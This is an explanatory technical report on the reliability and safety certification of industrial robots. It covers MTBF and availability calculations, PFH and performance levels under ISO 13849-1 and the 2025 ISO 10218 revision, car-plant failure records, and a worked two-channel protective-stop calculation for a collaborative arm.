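# Reliability and safety certification of robots that work near people in industry

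## Reliability and safety as separate requirements

Anyone who installs an industrial robot near people has to know how often it will stop working (its reliability) and how often it will fail in a way that could injure someone (its safety). A robot can do very well on one and badly on the other. Engineers calculate the two separately, and different people set the targets.

Fixed arms are bolted to the floor, usually inside a fenced cell. Collaborative arms are typically lighter and have built-in limits on speed, force or distance that allow people to work within their reach. Wheeled mobile robots carry goods around a building, sometimes with an arm on top. Humanoids have two arms and usually two legs, and most have to keep their balance while they work. *Robotics*, the 2025 edition of the International Organization for Standardization's robot safety standard ISO 10218-1, defines an industrial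 robot as one or more reprogrammable arms with at least three axes of movement, either fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform. The standard does not cover the hazards of mobility, including those of a wheeled robot driving or a humanoid walking.

ISO also avoids the trade term "collaborative robot". The companion standard for installed robots, ISO 10218-2 (*Robotics*, 2025), uses "collaborative" only to describe applications, because the risk depends on what the arm is doing and what surrounds it. For example, an arm that is harmless when handling a box of paper tissues may injure someone when handling a hot metal bolt.

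### Counting breakdowns

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the general machinery standard ISO 12100, defines a failure as the loss of the ability to perform as required. A failure is an event that leaves the machine in a state called a fault. If a robot's motor burns out, the burnout is the failure, and the robot has a fault until someone replaces the motor.

The usual measure of reliability is the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is total operating time divided by the number of failures. If ten robots run 6,000 hours each and fail twelve times among them, their MTBF is 5,000 hours. In the official online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), Electropedia's *mean operating time between failures* (2015) counts only operating hours and applies only to repairable machines. A separate entry, Electropedia's *time between failures* (2015),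 covers both running time and down time. Other industries use MTBF for that longer interval. IADC Lexicon's *Mean Time Between Failures*, from a glossary for oil drillers, includes repair time and warns that the two meanings are not at all the same. On the drillers' definition, a robot that runs for 100 hours and then takes 20 to repair has an MTBF of 120 hours, so slower repairs make the robot look more reliable. The IEC meaning applies throughout.

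An MTBF is also easily mistaken for a lifetime. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the chance of running for a time t without one is e^(−t/MTBF). A robot with an MTBF of 100,000 hours then has a 94% chance of completing a 6,000-hour working year without a failure, but only a 37% chance of reaching 100,000 hours without one. The constant rate is an assumption that does not hold for worn gearboxes and cables. According to Electropedia's *mean operating time to failure* (2015), the mean time equals one divided by the failure rate only when that rate does not change with age, and for a repaired machine only when the repair leaves it as good as new.

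How much a breakdown matters depends on how long it lasts. The general mathematics is in IEC's *Mathematical expressions for reliability, availability, maintainability and maintenance support terms* (2016). For a robot that alternates between running and repair, the share of planned time in which it can work comes down to

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean time to repair).

A robot that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes ten hours to repair has an availability of 99.0%. A robot that runs for ten hours between failures and takes six minutes to repair has the same availability, but staff have to attend to it a hundred times as often. A buyer should therefore also ask about interventions, the times when a person must pause, reset or help the robot. The maker may not count a dropped part that a worker picks up in twenty seconds as a failure, but enough of these interventions can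 take up most of a worker's shift.

### Counting dangerous failures

Safety engineers look at a much smaller part of the machine, its safety functions. A safety function is a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when someone opens the gate of its cell. A dangerous failure is one that can leave a safety function unable to act when needed.

If the coil burns out in a relay that cuts power to the motors, the contacts open and the robot stops. The breakdown disrupts production and counts toward the mean time between failures (MTBF), but the arm puts nobody at risk. If the contacts weld together instead, the robot keeps running as before and nothing appears in the maintenance log. The fault is discovered only when a person opens the gate and the arm keeps moving.

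The measure for failures of this sort is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures of a safety function per hour. The abbreviation comes from an older name, "probability of a dangerous failure per hour". ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on calculating PFH, treats it as the average rate at which demands on the safety function go unmet. For a simple chain of parts with no self-testing, PFH is the sum of the dangerous failure rates of the sensor, the logic and the relay, since a dangerous failure in any one of them can disable the chain.

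The PFH calculation deliberately excludes failures that leave the system in a safe state, such as a burnt-out coil. Otherwise, a part that often happened to fail safely could improve the result without any guarantee that it would do so next time. ISO also restricts PFH to random hardware failures and leaves design errors and software bugs to other requirements in the main standard, so a low PFH is not evidence that the software is free of bugs.

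### Two invented robots

Suppose that robot A stops every 100 hours, always safely, and that a technician needs half an hour to restart it. Its stop circuit has two channels that check each other, either of which can halt the arm alone, and its PFH is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Robot B runs for 100,000 hours between breakdowns and takes eight hours to repair. It has a single stop circuit with no monitoring.

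For robot B's circuit, ISO sets a limit on how good a PFH the designer may claim. However fine the parts, a single untested channel gets credit for a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years at most. That is 876,000 hours, or 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. With a hundred robots of each type, each working 6,000 hours a year, the figures are roughly these:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
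| MTBF | 100 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Time to repair | 0.5 hours | 8 hours |
| Availability | 99.50% | 99.99% |
| Breakdowns a year, 100 robots | 6,000 | 6 |
| PFH | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ at best |
| Dangerous failures a year, 100 robots | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Robot B breaks down a thousandth as often as robot A but fails dangerously about 23 times as often. A production manager would much prefer robot B. Its stop circuit, at 876,000 hours, is nearly nine times as reliable as the robot as a whole, but it protects people poorly because one fault is enough to defeat it and nothing reveals the fault beforehand. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a German guide to the control-system standard, explains that a single untested channel can reach at most PL c, the third of the five performance levels, and only if it uses well-tried components. If the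 risk requires a higher level, the designer has to change the circuit's structure, because better parts will not raise it above PL c.

Changing the structure to two channels reduces reliability, because either channel can stop the robot by mistake and twice as many parts can cause such a stop. The second channel does not help keep production going; ISO assumes in its calculations that no redundancy is there to increase availability. Some of robot A's stops may well result from the same structure that gives it a good PFH.

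Reliability also affects safety. Each time robot A stops, somebody walks up to it, which across the hundred robots makes 6,000 visits a year to a machine that could restart. ISO counts equipment reliability among the measures of inherently safe design because it limits people's exposure to hazards. Robot A's low MTBF is therefore an indirect safety concern, and it belongs in the estimate of how often people come near the arm. It does not change the PFH of a circuit like robot A's enough to show in the table.

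### Who sets the targets

The buyer sets the reliability target from the output the plant needs. The required MTBF is repair time × availability / (1 − availability), so a plant that needs 99.8% availability from a robot and can repair it in an hour needs an MTBF of about 500 hours. The target rises quickly when machines depend on one another. Ten copies of robot A in a row, with no stock of parts between them, form a line that works 95.1% of the time and loses nearly 300 hours in a 6,000-hour year. Ten copies of robot B would lose about five. The buyer multiplies the lost hours by the cost of an hour, compares the result with the price of a better machine or a faster repair crew, and may reasonably decide to accept the stoppages.

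A risk assessment sets the safety target. Under ISO 12100, the designer first fixes the limits of the machine, including foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each and decides whether it needs reducing. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), from the German statutory accident insurers, stresses that the designer starts the assessment by considering the machine without any protective measures. To reduce a risk, the designer first changes the design, then adds guards and protective devices, and uses warnings last.

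If a protective measure depends on the control system, the assessor asks how bad the injury could be, how often and how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The answers determine a required performance level, which corresponds to a range of PFH and to requirements for structure and testing. Two competent assessors may disagree. In ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, ISO (2023) acknowledges that any method of estimating risk will show some variance because the criteria are subjective. ISO considers risk tolerable when further feasible measures would not reduce it significantly, and feasibility includes financial feasibility. But the assessor does not consider the cost of a stopped production line when determining the required performance level.

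### The tiers of standards, and a missing number

Machine-safety standards come in three tiers:

- Type A standards give concepts and methods for all machinery. ISO 12100 is the type A standard for risk assessment.
- Type B standards deal with one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines. ISO 13849-1 belongs here, as do standards for two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive devices.
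- Type C standards give detailed requirements for a particular kind of machine. Both parts of ISO 10218 are type C.

Where a type C standard conflicts with the general rules, the type C standard takes precedence for machines built to it. The current edition of ISO 12100, which sets the general rules, dates from 2010 and is being replaced. A second draft of the replacement, ISO's *Safety of machinery*, has been voted on, and BSI, the British standards body, published a third in July 2026 as *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026).

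None of these standards sets a general minimum MTBF for a robot. ISO 10218-1 covers safe design, risk reduction and information for use. Its clauses address topics such as mechanical strength, stability, emergency stops, speed limits and the instruction handbook, but no clause covers uptime or the interval between breakdowns. ISO 10218-2 covers the installed application from design to disposal and has no such clause either. ISO 13849-1 comes closest, since it uses mean time to dangerous failure as one input to the performance level, but that figure describes only the parts that carry out a safety function. A robot that broke down often could therefore meet all of these standards, provided that it broke down safely and the risk assessment accounted for the people who restart it.

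### Compliance, certified components and approved installations

Suppliers often describe a robot as "certified" or "compliant", and the words can refer to quite different achievements.

Complying with a standard means that a product meets its requirements. The maker can check this itself or use an independent test house. DGUV explains that in the European Union, a machine built to a type C standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to satisfy the legal safety requirements which that standard covers. A robot arm that complies with ISO 10218-1 does so as an incomplete machine. Much of the danger will come from the gripper, workpiece and surroundings, which the arm does not yet have.

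A component certificate covers even less. A laser scanner or safety controller may come with a performance level and a PFH that an outside body has checked, and a designer can use those figures without knowing how the component works inside. Hauke and colleagues point out that the figures hold only under the maker's stated conditions of use, which may require the designer to add some of the fault detection outside the component. The figures also cover only one component of the safety function. If a scanner contributes 1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the controller 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the motor cut-off 8 × 10⁻⁸, the stop function has a PFH of 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the scanner's certificate accounts for half of it.

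Approval of an installed system covers a specific robot, task and location. Under ISO 10218-2, this work falls mainly to the integrator, the firm that combines the arm with its tools, program and safeguards. Before the application goes into service, someone has to verify and validate the guards and protective devices, the settings of the safety functions and, where contact with people is possible, the limits on force and pressure. A certified scanner on a compliant arm can still fail this check, for instance if the integrator has set a detection zone that is too short for the arm's stopping distance. Moving the robot to another task can invalidate the approval even if no component changes. Local law determines whether an outside body must take part.

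## Fixed industrial arms in car plants: claimed and observed failure rates

Car makers have used fixed robot arms in mass production since the 1970s, which provides a long record for checking the arm makers' reliability claims. These makers usually claim a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 40,000 to 100,000 hours, according to *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019), a trade article by the president of a firm that sells robot monitoring. KUKA's *Sustainably cost-efficient* (2021) gives 400,000 hours for the arm of a palletising robot. The few failure records from car plants point to much lower figures, partly because the makers' figures and the plant records count different things.

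### A failure rate for a fleet

An MTBF of 400,000 hours can come from 200 arms that each ran for 6,000 hours in a year, with three failures among them. Although 400,000 hours is 46 years of continuous running, this MTBF is not an arm's lifespan and can't be used to predict how the arms will behave at 60,000 hours.

In October 2021, KUKA published an MTBF of 400,000 hours for its new KR QUANTEC series. Bildl (2018), in *New KR QUANTEC*, a product manager's presentation of the series, had promised a "significantly improved MTBF" while the data sheet still listed the MTBF as to be determined. KUKA planned the first deliveries for April 2019, so an arm could have run for about 22,000 hours at most by the time the figure was published. The 400,000 hours must therefore rest on the combined hours of many arms, on calculations from their parts, or on experience with the previous series, of which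 KUKA had delivered about 100,000.

A robot's reliability, R(t), is the chance that it runs for a time t without failing. At a constant failure rate, R(t) = e^(−t/MTBF), so an arm with an MTBF of 400,000 hours has a 98.5% chance of getting through a 6,000-hour year. Formic's *When automation fails is the robot to blame*, a supplier's blog post, takes an MTBF of 100,000 hours to mean that a robot could run for more than 11 years without failing, but by this formula only a little over one in three would.

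A robot needs all of its joints, motors and cables to work, and its controller too. The probability that every part survives is the product of the separate probabilities, so the exponents add up. This gives the series rule:

1/MTBF = 1/MTBF₁ + 1/MTBF₂ + … + 1/MTBFₙ.

A robot's claimed failure rate depends heavily on which parts the claim covers. Six joints with an MTBF of 600,000 hours each make an arm with an MTBF of 100,000 hours. Adding a controller with an MTBF of 50,000 hours lowers the figure for the whole robot to about 33,000 hours. Bildl promised the improvement for the "entire robot mechanics" and the cables and hoses that supply the arm, which leaves out the controller.

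### When gears and cables wear out

A constant failure rate is a reasonable assumption only for the middle of a machine's life. Teledyne Vision Solutions' *Mean Time Between Failures (MTBF)*, a page about industrial cameras, describes the usual pattern as a bathtub curve, in which the failure rate falls at first as defective units drop out, stays level for a time, then rises as parts wear out. To address early failures, an American standard from ANSI (1992) sets an "infant mortality" test for new and rebuilt robots before they enter service. Bai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Fault data screening and failure rate prediction framework-based bathtub curve*, fitted a bathtub curve to fault data from industrial robots to find where the early period ends.

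Wear-out failures matter more in a car plant than early ones. ABB's *Product manual* (2015) for the IRB 2600 arm gives the gearboxes an expected life of 40,000 hours, which is less than seven years at 6,000 hours a year. It gives the cable harness an expected life of 40,000 hours in normal use and 20,000 in extreme use, such as tending a press.

Engineers often describe wear with the Weibull formula, R(t) = e^(−(t/η)^β), where R(t) is the share of parts still working at time t, η sets the time scale and β determines how the failure rate changes with age. The formula reduces to the exponential one when β = 1, and the failure rate rises with age when β is above 1. If gearboxes have a mean life of 40,000 hours and a constant failure rate, 61% of them would reach 20,000 hours and 22% would reach 60,000. With the same mean life and β = 3, the shares are 91% and 9%. Replacing a working gearbox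 because of its age makes sense only in the second case. Sakai and Amasaka (2007), in *The robot reliability design and improvement method*, used Weibull analysis of robot defects to estimate lifetimes and choose countermeasures, and Toyota adopted the method in its factories worldwide. ABB's *Data-based robot maintenance* recommends basing maintenance on the load on each robot, since two arms of the same age may have carried very different loads.

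Starr, Kennedy and Wynne (1994), in *Imaging technology for robot maintenance and calibration*, wrote that robots begin to wear out after 10 to 15 years of service. With support from Ford of Europe, they used a camera to measure how accurately gantry robots (which slide along overhead rails) returned to a programmed point. The robots had been working for about 15 years, and the plant needed accuracy within 1 mm. One robot's error rose from about 2 mm to 3 mm in an afternoon, then jumped to nearly 10 mm, and the robot failed.

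### Seven years of painting robots

The most useful published record comes from the paint shop of a car assembly plant. *Case Study on Reliability of Automotive Painting Shop Robots* (2015) used seven years of maintenance data to calculate each robot's mean time between failures (MTBF) and, from that, its reliability. Reliability ranged from 15% to 62% at 10,000 hours and from 2% to 39% at 20,000 hours.

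Turning the exponential formula round gives MTBF = −t / ln R(t), which recovers the failure rates behind these percentages:

| Robot | Reliability at 10,000 hours | Implied MTBF | Reliability at 20,000 hours | Implied MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 15% | 5,300 hours | 2% | 5,100 hours |
| Strongest | 62% | 20,900 hours | 39% | 21,200 hours |

The two columns of MTBFs agree because the study assumed a constant failure rate. For the same reason, the percentages at 20,000 hours are the squares of those at 10,000, apart from rounding, so they don't show whether the robots aged well or badly. *Study on robots failures in automotive painting line* (Majid and Fudzin, 2017) reports a lowest MTBF of 5,280 hours, which almost exactly matches the figure for the least reliable robot.

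The most reliable robot reached only about half of the lowest figure in the makers' usual range, and the least reliable reached about an eighth. Age is one likely reason. Fudzin (2017), in *Techno-economics Replacement Model of Painting Robots in Automotive Manufacturing Plant*, identified the robot with the highest failure rate, placed its upgrade in year 11 and proposed replacing it by the end of year 13. Those years are well into the period when Starr and colleagues expected wear. The robot's main problem was its servo motors, which drive the joints. Paint may have contributed, since ABB warns that severe chemical environments shorten the life of components.

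Plants and makers probably also count failures differently. A plant's maintenance log may include any fault that needed a technician, whereas a maker can count only inherent failures of the arm under stated conditions. The published results do not show how much of the gap each cause explains, nor do they show that any particular maker's claim was false.

Chance may also explain part of the fourfold spread between the robots. If each ran for 6,000 hours a year, the least reliable would fail about eight times in seven years and the most reliable about twice. With counts this small, even identical robots would differ noticeably.

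*Reliability and availability analysis for robot subsystem in automotive assembly plant* (Fudzin and Majid, 2015) reports that the least reliable robot in a paint shop series had a 38% chance of running for 5,000 hours without a failure. Under the series rule, the chance for the whole series was 2.8%, which implies a failure about every 1,400 hours.

*Reliability Analysis for Parallel-Serial Robots in Automotive Assembly Plant* (2015) gives two painting lines reliabilities of 0.029 and 0.119 at 5,000 hours, and 0.145 for the two in parallel, which is only slightly higher than the better line alone. The combined figure, 1 − (1 − 0.029)(1 − 0.119), is the chance that at least one line runs that long without a failure. The chance that both do is about 0.003. A parallel line keeps some cars moving while the other is repaired, but it maintains full output only if it has spare capacity.

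The lowest availability Fudzin and Majid found was 99.41%, for the same weak robot. With an MTBF of 5,280 hours, that implies an average repair time of about 31 hours, which may include waiting for parts. The case for replacing the robot was financial. Majid and Fudzin calculated that keeping it would cost 825,000 Malaysian ringgit in the sixth year of their comparison, while a new one would cost a minimum of about 766,000 a year.

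### The robot and the rest of its cell

An arm in a car plant shares its cell with tools, clamps, conveyors and sensors, any of which can stop production. Sickler reports that the average robot cell runs only 88% of the time and stops every 87 minutes, and that 80% of the stops are unrelated to the robot. Other suppliers have repeated these figures, but they are less well sourced than they appear.

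Sickler credits the 88% and the 87 minutes to the *International Journal of Performability Engineering* without naming a paper. The most likely source is a case study of one industrial robotic system that Tsarouhas and Fourlas published there in 2015. If so, the figures describe a single installation and are not an industry average.

The split by cause almost certainly comes from the Ford-supported work. Starr and colleagues attributed 20% of the downtime on automated lines to robots. Of that share, 45% came from positional failures and 25% from the drives, and Sickler gives the same percentages. The sample was more than 400 robots from five makers, but Sickler's article describes it as more than 400 factories, and Formic's post as a survey of 400 factory owners. Sickler also multiplies the 20% by the 12% of time that a cell is down, although the two numbers come from different equipment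 and are probably decades apart.

The original supports a narrower claim, that equipment other than the robots caused about four fifths of the lost time on car production lines of the early 1990s or before. The robots' share was not all broken machinery, because positional failures included collisions and unscheduled reprogramming.

More recent data point the same way. Alaka, Mpofu and colleagues (2025), in *Developing reliability centered maintenance in automotive robotic welding machines*, studied a spot-welding cell at a South African car-parts supplier from 2020 to 2022. Its availability was 70% to 72%, and production needed 97%. Among 460 maintenance faults, the commonest were these:

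| Fault | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Water supply | 95 | 21% |
| Dressing of the welding tips | 80 | 17% |
| Clamps | 60 | 13% |
| Light curtain | 60 | 13% |
| Robot stuck | 50 | 11% |

The light curtain, a safeguard that stops the cell when someone breaks its beams, failed more often than the robot got stuck. These shares are rough, since every count is a multiple of five, which suggests rounding. The paper's downtime table also adds up to only 77 hours, far too little to explain the poor availability of a cell that ran two 12-hour shifts. Still, a robot that never failed would have prevented only about a ninth of the recorded faults. Comparing a humanoid's factory record with an arm's is fair only if both records cover the same equipment.

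Car makers hold much better data than they publish. *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (2026) draws on a car maker's fleet of about 5,000 robots, but it aims to detect faults early from the gap between commanded and measured torque in each joint. It follows 21 robots, five of them with confirmed mechanical failures, for up to three years. The researchers needed failed robots to test their method, so five in 21 is not the fleet's failure rate. A count of failures and running hours across all 5,000 robots would settle most of the argument over the makers' claims.

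### Setting a target for a line of 200 robots

A plant can work out the MTBF it needs without relying on anyone's claims. Suppose a body shop has 200 robots in a row, with no stock of car bodies between them, so that one failed robot stops the line. The line makes 60 bodies an hour when running and is scheduled to run 6,000 hours a year, for a maximum of 360,000 bodies. If the plant wants 342,000, the line must run for 95% of the scheduled time, or 5,700 hours, and can be down for at most 300 hours.

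Those 300 hours have to cover every cause of stoppage. If the plant gives the robots a fifth, in line with the share that Starr and colleagues found, they may stop the line for 60 hours a year between them. That is 18 minutes per robot, or an availability of 99.995% each. The MTBF needed is

MTBF = robots × running hours × mean repair time / hours allowed = 200 × 5,700 × mean repair time / 60,

which comes to 19,000 hours for every hour of repair.

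| Mean repair time | Robot failures allowed per year | MTBF needed per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 120 | 9,500 hours |
| 1 hour | 60 | 19,000 hours |
| 2 hours | 30 | 38,000 hours |
| 4 hours | 15 | 76,000 hours |
| 8 hours | 7 or 8 | 152,000 hours |

Robots with an MTBF of 40,000 hours, the bottom of the makers' usual range, would meet the target if repairs took about two hours. Robots like the most reliable one in the paint shop would have to be repaired in little more than an hour, and robots like the least reliable one in 17 minutes. A line of 200 robots like the least reliable one, each taking 31 hours to repair, would be stopped more than half the time, even though each robot would be available 99.41% of the time.

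Repair time here runs from when the line stops until it starts again. It includes finding the fault, making the cell safe to enter, fetching the part and checking the robot's positions afterwards. Halving repair time improves availability as much as doubling the MTBF, and stocking a spare motor may be the cheaper way to achieve that gain.

The plant can also divide the line into sections with stocks of bodies between them. Four sections of 50 robots each would at best cut the required MTBF to a quarter, because a failure would stop only its own section. But to keep running during a one-hour repair, the next section needs 60 bodies in stock, and the repaired section must then run faster than normal to refill the stock.

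The owner of a fleet this size can test a maker's claim fairly quickly. In one year the 200 robots run for a total of 1.14 million hours. At an MTBF of 400,000 hours, they should have about three failures, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a thousand. The owner of a single robot could wait decades for comparable evidence. The test works only if buyer and maker have agreed on which failures to count. China's national standard, *Industrial robot mean working time between failures Calculation method* (2023), covers how to choose the sample, the test conditions and what counts as a fault, both at a test site and in the field. A purchase contract needs the same details, including whether the controller counts as part of the robot.

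## The protective stop of a collaborative arm: how its permitted failure rate is set and shown

A protective stop halts a robot when a safeguard detects a person. Suppose a UR5e, a collaborative arm made by Universal Robots, moves machined metal parts from a tray into a fixture. Every ten minutes a worker reaches through a light curtain to refill the tray, and the arm must stop before it can crush the worker's hand against the fixture.

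Universal Robots calls ISO's protective stop a "safeguard stop" and uses "protective stop" for stops unrelated to safety, according to its *Safety FAQ*. Its *UR e-Series Safety Functions and Safety I/O* (2018) lists a PFH (dangerous failures per hour) of 1.20 × 10⁻⁷ for the safeguard stop, or one dangerous failure in about 8.3 million hours.

During a safeguard stop, a category 2 stop, the motors keep their power while the safety system checks that the arm stays still. If the system detects a fault, it cuts the power at once, which is a category 0 stop. These stop categories describe only what happens to the power and are unrelated to the circuit categories used in PFH calculations, which have similar numbers.

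A plant can't check a PFH this low by watching its robots. A car plant with 200 robots could test an MTBF claim within a year, but it would expect only one dangerous failure of the stop in about seven years. Designers therefore determine from the hazard how reliable the stop must be, then calculate whether the circuit meets that requirement.

### From the hazard to a required performance level

The table gives the PFH band that IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, lists for each performance level in ISO 13849-1, and the corresponding safety integrity levels (SIL).

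| Performance level | PFH | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

A safety function at PL d has a chance of dangerous failure of at least 1 in 10 million and below 1 in a million per hour of operation. The UR5e's safeguard stop is near the lower end of that range.

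To find the required level, the designer uses a risk graph, a decision tree with three questions. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, an earlier edition of the German guide to the standard, explain how to answer them:

- **Severity.** S1 is a slight injury that normally heals. S2 is a serious and normally irreversible injury, or death.
- **Exposure.** F2 applies if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Otherwise the answer is F1. Five people entering once each count the same as one person entering five times.
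- **Avoidance.** P1 means that a person could get clear under certain conditions, and P2 that a person hardly could.

| | Avoidance possible (P1) | Avoidance scarcely possible (P2) |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare exposure (S1, F1) | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent exposure (S1, F2) | b | c |
| Serious injury, rare exposure (S2, F1) | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent exposure (S2, F2) | d | e |

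At the tray, a metal part pressed into a hand could do permanent damage, so severity is S2. The worker visits every ten minutes, so exposure is F2. The required level then depends on whether the worker could pull the hand away. If the arm approaches slowly and there is room to move, the rating is P1 and the stop needs PL d. If the arm can accelerate quickly, the rating is P2 and the stop needs PL e.

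The assessor cannot choose P1 just because the robot's program moves the arm slowly, since a control fault could speed the arm up. A separate safety function that limits the speed may count, because it works independently of the stop under assessment.

The standard also lets the designer lower the result by one level if reliability data or the accident history of similar machines indicate that a hazardous event is unlikely. Hauke and colleagues use a paper-cutting guillotine to show the limit of this allowance. Its operators reach under the blade all day, which gives PL e. Accidents on such guillotines are rare, but that may be because existing ones already have PL e safeguards, so the record can't justify a lower level for a new one.

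### What changed in ISO 10218:2025

The 2011 edition of the robot standard set the same requirement for all of the robot's own safety functions, so few designers needed the risk graph for them. It required either PL d with a category 3 circuit, which has two channels so that no single fault can disable the function, or SIL 2 with the same tolerance of a single fault.

The 2025 edition largely replaces this rule with a default level for each function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the standards committee, gives some of the defaults for installed applications:

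- An emergency stop needs PL c.
- A protective stop needs PL d.
- Reduced speed, a limit of at most 250 mm/s, needs PL d.
- An enabling function, which stops the robot if the person holding the control releases it or grips it too hard, needs PL d where the application requires one.

The emergency stop has the lowest default because it is a backup for when guards and protective devices have failed or someone has defeated them, and it works only if a person notices the danger and reaches the button. A protective stop, by contrast, has to work every time the worker refills the tray.

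A designer can accept the default or justify departing from it with a fuller risk assessment, which takes more documentation. The contents page of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) lists the annex with these defaults as normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it, including its rules for departing from a default. IBF Solutions, however, calls the annex informative, which would make it guidance only.

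For the tray, the risk graph leaves the choice between PL d and PL e to the assessor's judgement, and the default of PL d settles it. An integrator who believes the worker could not pull away in time still has good reason to slow the arm, move the tray or build the stop to PL e.

The new edition also requires more safety functions. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), Nelson Shea, a compliance officer at Universal Robots, counts more than 20 in the part of the standard that covers the robot itself, up from just a few in 2011. She says every maker has gaps to close, and expects the old edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027.

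### Weak robots and all the others

The 2011 rule applied equally to an arm that could break a rib and one that could barely push a cup off a table. The new edition puts the weakest robots in a class of their own. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, give the three limits that a Class I robot must meet:

- Its moving parts have a mass of 10 kg or less.
- Its top speed is 250 mm/s or less.
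- The greatest force it can exert is 50 newtons or less, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag.

The robot must be physically unable to exceed these limits. A robot that can exceed any of them is Class II, and an arm that can move faster than the speed limit remains Class II even if a safety function slows it down. The UR5e is Class II, since users can raise its 250 mm/s programming limit with a slider.

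The safety functions of a Class I robot need only PL b, which a single channel without monitoring can achieve. In *Changes to ISO 10218*, Taczała (2025), a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, suggests using such robots to handle test tubes or place small electronic components, but warns that they can still be dangerous in poor working conditions.

The lower requirement may also leave work for the integrator. If a Class I arm carries something sharp or hot, the application may need a stop at PL c or higher. Ferraro and colleagues consider a stop function that combines a PL b stop in the arm with a PL c stop in the gripper. If the PFH of each part is unknown, the integrator can claim at most PL b for the whole function. The integrator must then add an external safety function or find an arm with a better circuit. Either step may cancel much of the saving from buying a simpler robot.

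### Calculating the PFH of a two-channel circuit

The integrator has to take the maker's figure for the UR5e and add the PFH of the equipment that detects the hand and signals the arm. Suppose this equipment is a category 3 circuit with two identical channels, each containing a sensor, a logic unit and a relay. The mean times to dangerous failure (MTTFd) of these components are 150, 300 and 100 years respectively.

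A dangerous failure of any part disables its channel, so the failure rates add up, as they did for the joints of an arm:

1/MTTFd = 1/150 + 1/300 + 1/100 = 6/300 = 1/50.

Each channel therefore has an MTTFd of 50 years. If the channels differed, with MTTFd values of C₁ and C₂, the designer would combine them with the formula

MTTFd = ⅔ × [C₁ + C₂ − 1/(1/C₁ + 1/C₂)].

Channels of 50 and 100 years would count as 78 years each.

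A mean time to dangerous failure of 50 years, or 438,000 hours, gives one channel a rate of 2.28 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which on its own is only enough for PL c. A second channel helps less if a failure of the first goes unnoticed. At a constant failure rate, each channel has a 33% chance of failing dangerously within 20 years, the usual design life, and the chance that both do is 11%.

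**Diagnostic coverage.** The circuit therefore has to test itself. For example, a relay can have an extra contact that signals the relay's position, so the logic can detect a welded contact and keep the arm stopped. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the rate of dangerous failures that such tests detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. Keyence's *PL Parameters* lists the standard's ranges, in which coverage is low from 60% to below 90%, medium from 90% to below 99%, and high from 99%.

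The average for a channel gives more weight to the parts that fail more often:

average DC = (DC₁/MTTFd₁ + DC₂/MTTFd₂ + DC₃/MTTFd₃) / (1/MTTFd₁ + 1/MTTFd₂ + 1/MTTFd₃).

Suppose the tests catch 99% of dangerous failures in the sensor, 90% in the logic and 60% in the relay. The average is 78%, which is low, because the relay accounts for half of all the dangerous failures. Raising the relay's coverage to 90% brings the average to 93%, which is medium. Perfect tests on the logic would instead add less than two percentage points.

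A voltage surge, an overheated cabinet or a crushed cable can disable both channels at once, which is called a common-cause failure. ISO 13849-1 has a checklist of precautions, such as separating the wiring and using different technologies in the two channels, and the circuit must score at least 65 points out of 100. The standard's calculation then assumes that 2% of dangerous failures affect both channels. For the 50-year channels, common causes therefore contribute 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. If the true share were 10%, they alone would contribute 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

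**Reading the table.** The designer can now look up the PFH. Omron's *パフォーマンスレベル* (Japanese for "performance level") reproduces the table from the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. It has no row for 50 years, so a cautious designer uses the row for 47:

| Circuit | Diagnostic coverage | PFH | Performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1: one channel, well-tried parts | none | 2.43 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
| Category 2: one channel with regular tests | low | 1.24 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
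| Category 2 | medium | 6.49 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| Category 3: two channels | low | 3.35 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| Category 3 | medium | 1.34 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| Category 4: two channels, nearly all faults detected | high | 5.76 × 10⁻⁸ | e |

Every row has the same MTTFd, so the 42-fold variation in PFH comes only from how the designer arranges and tests the parts. With medium coverage, common causes account for about a third of the category 3 PFH, which limits the improvement possible from better tests.

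The table also helps to explain another change in the 2025 robot standard. Ferraro and colleagues report that a Class II robot's safety function no longer needs category 3 if it reaches PL d or SIL 2 with a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, and Taczała gives the same limit. This limit matches the table's entry for a category 2 circuit with medium coverage and an MTTFd of 62 years. A category 2 circuit with 50-year parts would reach PL d but miss the limit. A category 2 circuit must also test itself either whenever someone triggers the stop or at least 100 times as often, which means at least every six seconds if a worker triggers it every ten minutes.

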